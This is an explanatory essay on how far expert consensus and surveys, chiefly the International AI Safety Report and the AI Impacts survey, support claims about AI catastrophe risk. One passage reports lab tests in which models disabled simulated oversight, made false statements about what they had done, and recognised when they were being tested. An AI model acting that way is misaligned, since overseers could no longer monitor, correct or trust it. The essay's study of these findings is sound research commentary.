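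**Social diversity** means that the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several types of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If tobacco companies had funded all the studies, the evidence would look just as varied, but the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would. He compares diversity to randomization in a drug trial, which protects against unknown sources of bias as well as known ones. Climate science does well on funding and nationality, as the cases of Exxon and Muller suggest, though researchers from rich countries still write a large share of the papers.

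A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct, but the agreement itself adds no support, so an observer has to look at the experts' reasons.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 agreed to support this shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor.

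Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, involved 96 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Brazil and South Korea chose university researchers, the United States and the United Kingdom chose people from government departments, and Japan chose someone from Sony. A separate writing group, mostly from universities and research organizations, had full discretion over the text. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's process gives governments less chance to water down the findings, but nominating a panelist does not commit a government to any of them.

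*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept most of this arrangement, with more than 30 writers and over 100 contributing experts. Representatives of companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. This time 29 countries nominated panelists. The United States had a panelist in 2025 but declined to back the 2026 edition.

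AI changes so quickly that an annual assessment can be out of date when it appears. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it came out the next month, OpenAI announced results from its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note about the results. The team later published two shorter updates, on capabilities in October 2025 and on risk management in November, because the field was evolving too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

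### Agreement and disagreement on loss of control

Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 edition describes several present harms as well established, including scams, fake sexual images, biased outputs and privacy violations. It also reports "broad consensus" that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It reports no consensus on how likely a loss of control is within the next several years. Some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

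The 2026 edition reaches a similar position with more evidence, concluding that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models could also tell when researchers were testing them. But AI agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

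That conclusion rests on research published before December 2025. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so an observer should not assume it holds for the newest models.

The International AI Safety Report found little consensus about how fast capabilities would improve by 2030, or about which capabilities a loss of control would require. Experts who doubt the most extreme outcomes argue that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others think human extinction is plausible. The report judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether the behavior seen in today's systems would lead to a loss of control.

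The International AI Safety Report records most disagreements among experts with phrases such as "some experts", followed by references to published work. Readers learn what each side thinks but not how many experts hold each view, and "some" could mean 5% of the field or 45%. Forecasts occasionally fill the gap. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, while superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

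Publishing the disagreement is still much better than hiding it, which is what the geneticists did in 1956. By Dellsén's argument, publishing it also makes the consensus the writers do report more credible.

### How the AI report fares on Miller's conditions

The AI report only partly meets the condition of social calibration. Researchers have common tests for existing systems, though companies may have trained their models on some of the questions. For loss of control, even the definition is loose. The 2026 version includes cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and the outcomes range from the marginalization of humanity to its extinction. Two experts who both call loss of control "likely" may therefore have very different events in mind.

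A more serious problem is that experts have no agreed standard for what a laboratory result implies about future systems. When a model disables a simulated monitor, one researcher may see an early warning and another may blame the contrived instructions. Climate scientists can eventually settle similar disputes by checking predictions against the temperature record.

Different kinds of evidence about existing systems largely agreed. Tests of long tasks, self-copying and deception all suggested that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control. The evidence about future systems consists of modeling exercises, controlled experiments and theoretical arguments, and researchers draw conflicting conclusions from it.

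Social diversity is the condition that the AI report meets best. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction; Arvind Narayanan, who has criticized such warnings; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. But the diversity has limits, since several of the writers work for organizations that focus on AI risk. AI companies also produce much of the evidence, and according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations summary of a newer assessment, developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology. Miller's tobacco example shows why that is a problem, although company tests that reveal dangerous behavior are more credible than tests that find none, because companies would usually prefer to find none.

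The newer assessment is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Minkara, at the UN's information center in Washington, says the panel will report every year. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, so the panel is at least geographically diverse. But Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, is also one of the panel's two chairs, so agreement between the two assessments would be weaker evidence than if different people had led them.

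A layperson therefore had good reason to accept the AI report's conclusion that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, because the people involved included some who were very worried about AI and might have been expected to resist that conclusion. The report offers no consensus to defer to on how likely a loss of control is in the future. A politician who says that scientists have either established or dismissed the danger misrepresents the report.

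### Is doubting AI risk like denying climate change?

Some people who worry about AI compare those who dismiss the danger to climate deniers. In both cases, they see a demand for certainty before anyone acts and an industry with a great deal of money at stake. The comparison is useful to campaigners because the climate consensus has been used to persuade people. In Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, Cook reasons that people who think climate scientists agree will also think action is needed.

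Critics of the comparison answer that AI risk has no comparable body of measurement. Climate scientists can measure the planet's warming, but nobody has observed an AI system permanently escape human control, let alone cause human extinction. Doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe also differs from climate denial because a recognized group of experts shares the doubt, whereas almost the whole field of climate science accepts the claim that deniers reject. Calling the AI doubters deniers assumes a consensus that Bengio's contributors looked for and did not find.

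A defender of the analogy can reply that climate science once lacked some of this evidence too. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. At the time, human-caused warming did not stand out clearly from natural variation. Governments that waited for clearer evidence lost decades in which they could have cut emissions. The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society vulnerable.

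This is a good argument against demanding proof before taking precautions, but claims about AI risk still have a weaker scientific basis than climate science had in 1979. Charney's panel had laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and models that estimated how much warming a given amount of the gas would cause. AI researchers have no accepted way to estimate the probability of losing control of a model from its capabilities. They could start to close that gap by predicting how often the next generation of models will evade oversight in a specified test, and then checking their predictions.

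## The AI Impacts survey and its median 5% chance of extinction

The International AI Safety Report describes experts' views about catastrophe but doesn't count how many experts hold each one. The longest-running survey that tries to do this is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts published the latest results, from the 2024 wave, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Earlier waves had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

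The survey is best known for finding that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. Most of the argument about that figure concerns the 2023 wave, the largest of the four.

### How AI Impacts chose and reached researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain how they ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For 2023 they collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at one of five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal (JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. In 2022 they had invited only a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML.

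Publication is a good criterion for choosing respondents because anyone can check it and the organizers can't favor people whose opinions they like. But it selects for skill at technical AI research, which is only part of what someone needs to judge the chance of catastrophe.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first offered $50 to a random group of 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group was much more likely to answer, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment also gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. The team sent at least four reminders. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, and the team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

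Most respondents saw only some of the questions, in randomly assigned versions. This lets the researchers test for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's wording or format. Randomly formed groups should have similar opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

### The four questions about extinction

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and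 severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the three included the assumption that HLMI will exist.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
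| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median estimate of the chance that AI would ruin humanity was 5% for AI advances in general, but 10% for loss of control of AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question includes how it would happen.

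The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% reflects a small shift in responses. Because respondents favored round numbers, the median, or middle answer, jumped from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rose from 47% to 51%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. An observer who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it is the probability they would get, on average, by adopting a random respondent's view. The median's advantage is that a few careless answers can't move it far. Both summaries are defensible, and the 5% that people usually quote is the lower one.

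Question format also affected the answers. The mean was 9% when people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, and between 14% and 19% when largely the same people were asked only about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, one would expect the five-way question to produce the higher mean, since it assumes that HLMI arrives and its worst category could include disasters short of extinction.

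Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In another part of the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to think that the danger is real but that the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

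### How far the silent 85% could change the result

Non-response bias is the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from people who don't. A simple equation shows how large it could be here:

share of all researchers = 0.15 × share of respondents + 0.85 × share of non-respondents

Suppose half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Because only 15% of the researchers invited responded, that half makes up 7.5% of everyone invited. If none of the non-respondents agreed with them, the share among all the invited researchers would be 7.5%, and if all of them did, it would be 92.5%. Without further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere in between. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size is about two percentage points, but it covers only random sampling error. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the range if 85% of them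 still didn't respond.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the method, defends the response rate as normal. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons suggest that AI Impacts recruited competently, but they are not evidence that the researchers who didn't respond agree with those who did.

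The extremes of the range are far-fetched because they require all the non-respondents to hold the same view. A more realistic worry is that researchers who take the risk seriously were more likely to answer. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, outnumbering the other respondents by about 1.4 to 1. If such people were k times as likely to answer as their colleagues, the ratio among all researchers would be 1.4/k to 1.

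| How much likelier worried researchers were to answer | Share of all researchers giving 5% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 2 times | 41% |
| 3 times | 31% |
| 5 times | 22% |
| 10 times | 12% |

So the survey supports some claims much better than others. The claim that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance of extinction fails if worried researchers were only about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. The claim that at least a fifth of researchers give 5% or more would hold even if worried researchers were five times as likely to answer.

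### Evidence about who stayed away

Researchers who dislike questions about extinction might have quit partway through. But in 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if everyone who left or skipped the later extinction question were among the least concerned. The 2022 survey is weaker on this point because only 73% of its respondents finished.

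Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Some may have left because of that mention. Even if all 492 would have given less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome, 49% of the people who opened the survey would still have given 5% or more, compared with 58% of those who answered.

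Most of the researchers who did not respond never opened the survey, and the invitation did not mention risk, so they had little reason to refuse because of it. Some could still have guessed the topic, because the emails named some of the organizers and linked to earlier waves, which had received a lot of publicity. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and got similar response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

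Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps matter only if the groups also hold different opinions. Industry and academic researchers had the same median of 5% on the extinction questions. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so the shortage of Asian respondents probably made the survey slightly understate the field's concern. Demographic checks can't rule out bias within a group, though, because two professors of the same age, sex and country may have different views about the future,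 and those views may affect whether they answer surveys about it.

Grace admits that people's views on AI risk can affect whether they take the survey. People who work on AI safety often know about the survey and like it, and a few have written to make sure that their colleagues were invited. Of the 12 people who explained why they declined the 2024 survey, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention shifting from present risks to long-term ones. Twelve people are far too few to give a reliable rate.

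### People who had hardly thought about the subject

The best evidence that activists did not dominate the sample comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Anyone whose career is about AI risk would presumably choose that answer. If we exclude this group and assume that all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents still did so.

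AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a view about it. This is a strong answer to the charge that campaigners produced the 5% figure, even if campaigners were badly overrepresented in the whole sample.

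But the same finding makes the figure less useful as evidence of danger. The survey illustrated the option "very little" with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". People who can't remember thinking about whether machines might end human civilization, and who have a few seconds to estimate the probability, are giving a first reaction. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that reaction would be unreliable even from a brilliant engineer. If these respondents would have typed 5% whether or not the danger was real, their answers add no evidence, no matter how many people responded.

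The median was 9% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", but it's unclear whether an observer should give their answers more weight. Thinking about the subject may have helped them see the danger, or people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues warn that their data can't be used to separate these explanations. A better test would be to pay researchers who had given the subject little thought to study the arguments on both sides for several days, and then ask them again. Since these researchers wouldn't have chosen the topic themselves, any change in their answers would more likely be due to the arguments.

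### The criticisms by Dietterich and Mitchell

When the 2023 results made headlines, several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He had received an invitation, read the questions and declined, so he is an example of someone who didn't respond because of his opinions.

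Dietterich thought that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. He objected especially to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI would exist, an assumption not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

He is right about the question on overall impact, and quoting its result without the assumption that HLMI will exist overstates the risk for anyone who doubts it ever will. But the three direct questions about extinction didn't include that assumption, and their medians were the same or higher. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because being asked about extinction several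 times suggests to respondents that somebody takes it seriously, and some may answer accordingly. Comparing the randomly assigned versions can't detect this effect, because all of them mention extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it. He complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI would be capable of, or when. Grace partly concedes the point in the FAQ, writing that nobody can tell how much of the stated probability belongs to literal extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power or other very bad outcomes. She sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. "A 5% chance of extinction" therefore only loosely describes even what the researchers said.

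Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics, when it expanded the survey from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues had much the same opinions as authors from the original two. This suggests that the choice among technical venues matters little, but it is weak evidence about what ethicists think. There are probably too few ethicists to shift a median based on 2,778 people. But some of them know more about how AI will affect society than the average author of a technical paper, and a survey could report their answers separately.

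Mitchell had also ignored her invitation, because she doesn't generally reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people would do the same and leave the survey to junior researchers and those "keen to have their voices heard". The citation figures support her suspicion about who responds, but they don't suggest that it changed the result much. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, as did 56% of those with at least 10,000. Time in the field made more difference. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their current field, the share was 48%, so their median was below 5%.

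Other critics objected to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that has made existential risk from AI one of its main causes. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please funders, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias if the goal were to introduce it. The more convincing defense is that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymized answers, so a suspicious reader can redo the calculations, though the data can't show whether other organizers would have asked different questions.

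### Whether "5%" can mean a much smaller number

People rarely have to express very small probabilities, and a respondent who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may still type a small whole-number percentage. Ezra Karger and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked college graduates about extinction in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

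AI Impacts offers several replies. Somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant it while everyone who wrote 5% meant a chance near zero. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk have probably seen other examples of unlikely events, yet they give slightly higher numbers. Nobody has established that the "1 in X" format reveals people's real beliefs, and examples as rare as death by lightning may lower their answers.

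The first reply deals with rounding, but some respondents may have had no number in mind and written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The survey's history partly fits this reading. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while AI went from winning at Go to writing essays and computer programs. A figure based on close study of the technology might have moved over that time. The answers were not completely fixed, though, since between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

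This doubt affects the median much more than the mean. On the broadest extinction question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If they had all meant zero, the median would be zero, but the mean would fall only from 16% to about 13% at the lowest, because most of it comes from people who gave large numbers. Those large numbers are also doubtful, since someone who writes 50% may mean only that they have no idea.

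AI Impacts could settle part of this with little extra work, because it already assigns question versions at random. It could give half of the next sample the "1 in X" format, some with the examples and some without. If the researchers' answers fell a thousandfold, the 5% would be mostly a result of asking for a percentage, but if they barely changed, critics would have to drop the objection.

### A common opinion and an unmeasured risk

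The survey is most persuasive as evidence that some AI researchers, and not only outsiders and eccentrics, take extinction from AI seriously. Even if worried researchers were five times as likely to answer as others, about one researcher in five would give an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. Surveys by other teams also found concern, though with lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Two of the researchers who ran it had also worked on the 2016 wave, so it was not fully independent. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, which only about 5% of the target group answered, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

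Most AI researchers would have answered zero if they knew of a simple technical reason why AI could never cause human extinction, and close to 100% if they knew of a proof that it would. Their actual answers would be very unlikely in either case, so a layperson can be fairly confident that the field has no such refutation or proof. This conclusion requires the respondents to know their own subject, but not to be good at forecasting.

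In 2023, 35% of the researchers asked said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Concern about the pace of AI may have grown between the two surveys, but their questions differ, so the results don't measure a trend.

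The 5% figure summarizes opinions, many of them formed on the spot, and it changes with the wording of the question and the choice between median and mean. Unlike an actuary's estimate of the chance of a house fire, which comes from counting fires, it does not measure the risk. An observer who began at 1% or 20% has no good reason to move to 5% just because the median researcher is there. Despite their dispute, Grace and Dietterich make similar recommendations. Grace, who calls the forecasts rough estimates, thinks the right response is often more dedicated analysis of the dangers, and Dietterich wants funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

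## How survey results are used in public argument

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median of 5%, because the two surveys measured different things.

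### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from an online repository of research papers. They identified 165,226 people who had written AI-related papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them at random. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question about worries.

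The UCL survey's response rate is 7.6% if it counts everyone who started, as the paper does, or 4.3% if it counts only the people whose answers the team analyzed. The 2023 AI Impacts survey reached 15%. Anyone who rejects the AI Impacts median of 5% because most researchers didn't respond should be at least as doubtful about the UCL result. Still, UCL's finding that 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk is fairly robust. If those researchers had been only half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would still be under 7%.

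The UCL sample is broader than the AI Impacts one. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, which partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's complaint that AI Impacts left out the ethics conferences. The paper came out in March 2026 and Nature reported on the survey in April, but the answers date from June and July 2024, and AI systems improved a great deal in between.

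The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Fears about advanced AI fell into several categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
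| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

"Alignment and control" covers worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control. Together with "existential risk", it accounts for between 4.0% and 7.4% of the answers. The total is uncertain because one answer could fall into two categories, so adding the shares may count some people twice. At 7.4%, a combined category would rank above jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues did combine categories for worries about how people use AI, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

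Even the last five rows of the table add up to only 12%, and some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. The paper's example of an "advanced AI" answer is a remark that AGI is "the most interesting one". Most researchers didn't think of losing control of AI when asked for their greatest worry, however one groups the answers.

### Why the 3% and the 5% are compatible

Suppose every AI researcher believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of filling elections with fake videos. They might all answer "misinformation" to the UCL question. AI Impacts would then report a median extinction risk of 5%, while UCL would report that 0% of researchers were most worried about extinction, and both would be correct.

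Researchers who don't name a harm as their top worry may still care about it. In the UCL survey, only 4% named privacy when asked an open question about their top worry. But when they could choose several harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three.

The 3% has some bearing on how seriously to take the 5%. Someone who sincerely believes there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will kill everyone might be expected to mention it when asked what worries them most, though people may worry less about a remote catastrophe than about a likely nuisance. Still, the UCL result fits the suspicion that many of the researchers who answered 5% had no settled belief about extinction.

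The two surveys otherwise had similar results. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. AI Impacts also found an optimistic majority. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% agreed AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the survey didn't define AGI. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

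O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as though they had privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty and diversity of their views. The first complaint is fair for estimates of extinction risk, because nobody has had the practice that would make a quick guess reliable. The second applies better to news reports than to the AI Impacts survey, which published the full distribution of answers. Open-ended questions also hide how worried respondents are about anything they didn't write down.

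### How the results became headlines

An article about the survey changed the meaning of the 3% figure before the paper appeared. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, wrote it in October 2025 under the headline "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". But the survey never asked researchers whether they were concerned about that threat. The text under the headline is more careful. It gives 3% as the share who were *most* worried about existential risk and adds that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

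Tech Brew (2025) had already drawn a different story from the same survey. It reported that about half of the researchers thought AGI inevitable, and that four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Someone who read only that report might think researchers expect AGI and are uneasy about the rush, while someone who read only Karanam's headline would think they aren't worried.

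The 5% figure was distorted more. Scientific American correctly reported that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. But Breezy Scroll, a small news site, wrote that almost 58% of scholars believed there was "a 5% risk". Those respondents had given *at least* 5%, and some had given far more. Leaving out "at least" makes a wide range of opinions look like agreement on a number.

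Decrypt, a technology news site, misreported the survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction as the share of people who expected it. Suppose five of 100 researchers are certain that AI will cause extinction and the other 95 are certain it won't. The median estimate is 0%. If all 100 instead put the chance at 5%, the median is 5%, though none of them expects extinction. Decrypt's readers would have pictured something like the first group, in which a few alarmists are thought mistaken by the rest. The survey's result was closer to the second, in which the whole field sees a modest danger.

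The best-known misreading appeared in the New York Times in March 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that AI Impacts had surveyed over 700 leading academics and researchers behind the top AI companies, and that half of them saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. In the 2022 survey, the median was 10% on a question about humans failing to control AI, but only some of the 738 respondents saw that question. On the broader question about extinction from AI advances, the median was 5%, so no more than half of those who answered could have gone above 5%. On another question, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but AI Impacts had told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist.

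So "half" and "10%" both come from real results, but the essay was wrong to present the most alarming version as the view of everyone surveyed. It misdescribed the respondents even more seriously, since AI Impacts had invited people who published at two machine-learning conferences, and many of them had no connection to the leading companies. The Decoder made a similar but milder mistake about the 2023 survey, calling the respondents attendees of six conferences when they had published at five conferences or in a journal.

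In comments to reporters quoted by Breezy Scroll, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, said that "most AI researchers" don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity. She added that this general belief was more telling than the exact percentage. She is right that the general belief matters more, but non-response bias is possible, so the survey supports "most" only for the researchers who answered.

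Some public arguments appeal to expert agreement without citing any survey. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, attacked the AI company Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins by asserting that "experts agree" this will rapidly create systems we cannot control. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, adds that "most experts believe" so. Neither claim comes with a count of the experts who hold this view. The signatures of the psychologist Steven Pinker and the other prominent people the institute names don't provide one, because the statement they signed was against Anthropic's political influence and its bid for technological dominance.

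Eight days earlier, Conitzer (2026) had argued in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. One computer scientist's uncertainty doesn't refute a claim about most experts, but it is a reason to ask who counted them. The same question applies to reports from insiders. According to Common Dreams, the researcher Jacob Coxon said on resigning from Anthropic that many colleagues in the industry privately fear that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was in a good position to hear such fears, but an outsider can't tell whether "many" means ten people or half the staff.

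### What such claims do to readers

Critics of the extinction debate worry that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

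This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of concern, at least over the few minutes an online experiment lasts. But newspapers have limited space and politicians have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other topics in news coverage and politics.

Hoes and Gilardi varied what headlines said about AI but did not test the effect of reporting expert opinion. A more direct test would randomly assign readers to four groups and show the first the 5% result, the second the 3% result, the third both results with an explanation, and the fourth neither. If the first two groups formed very different ideas of what researchers think, journalists' choice of survey would matter a great deal. Readers may also treat a dozen articles about the 5% median as separate evidence even though they all cite one survey, which is the illusion of consensus that Yousif and colleagues found.

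### The airplane argument

The New York Times essay also asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash. A blunter version is that you shouldn't board a plane if 30% of experts think it will explode. Campaigners like the argument because it doesn't require consensus. Most people would refuse to board even if the other 70% were sure the plane was safe.

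The argument makes one claim about what to believe and another about what to do, and one can easily be true without the other. Suppose one plane in a million has a fatal fault, and an engineer who inspects planes spots the fault 90% of the time and wrongly condemns a sound plane once in 10,000 inspections. The engineer's warning then has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, which raises the probability of a fault from one in a million to about 0.9%. A passenger who hears the warning should believe that the plane is almost certainly fine but should still stay off it, because a 0.9% chance of death is far too great a risk to take just to arrive on time.

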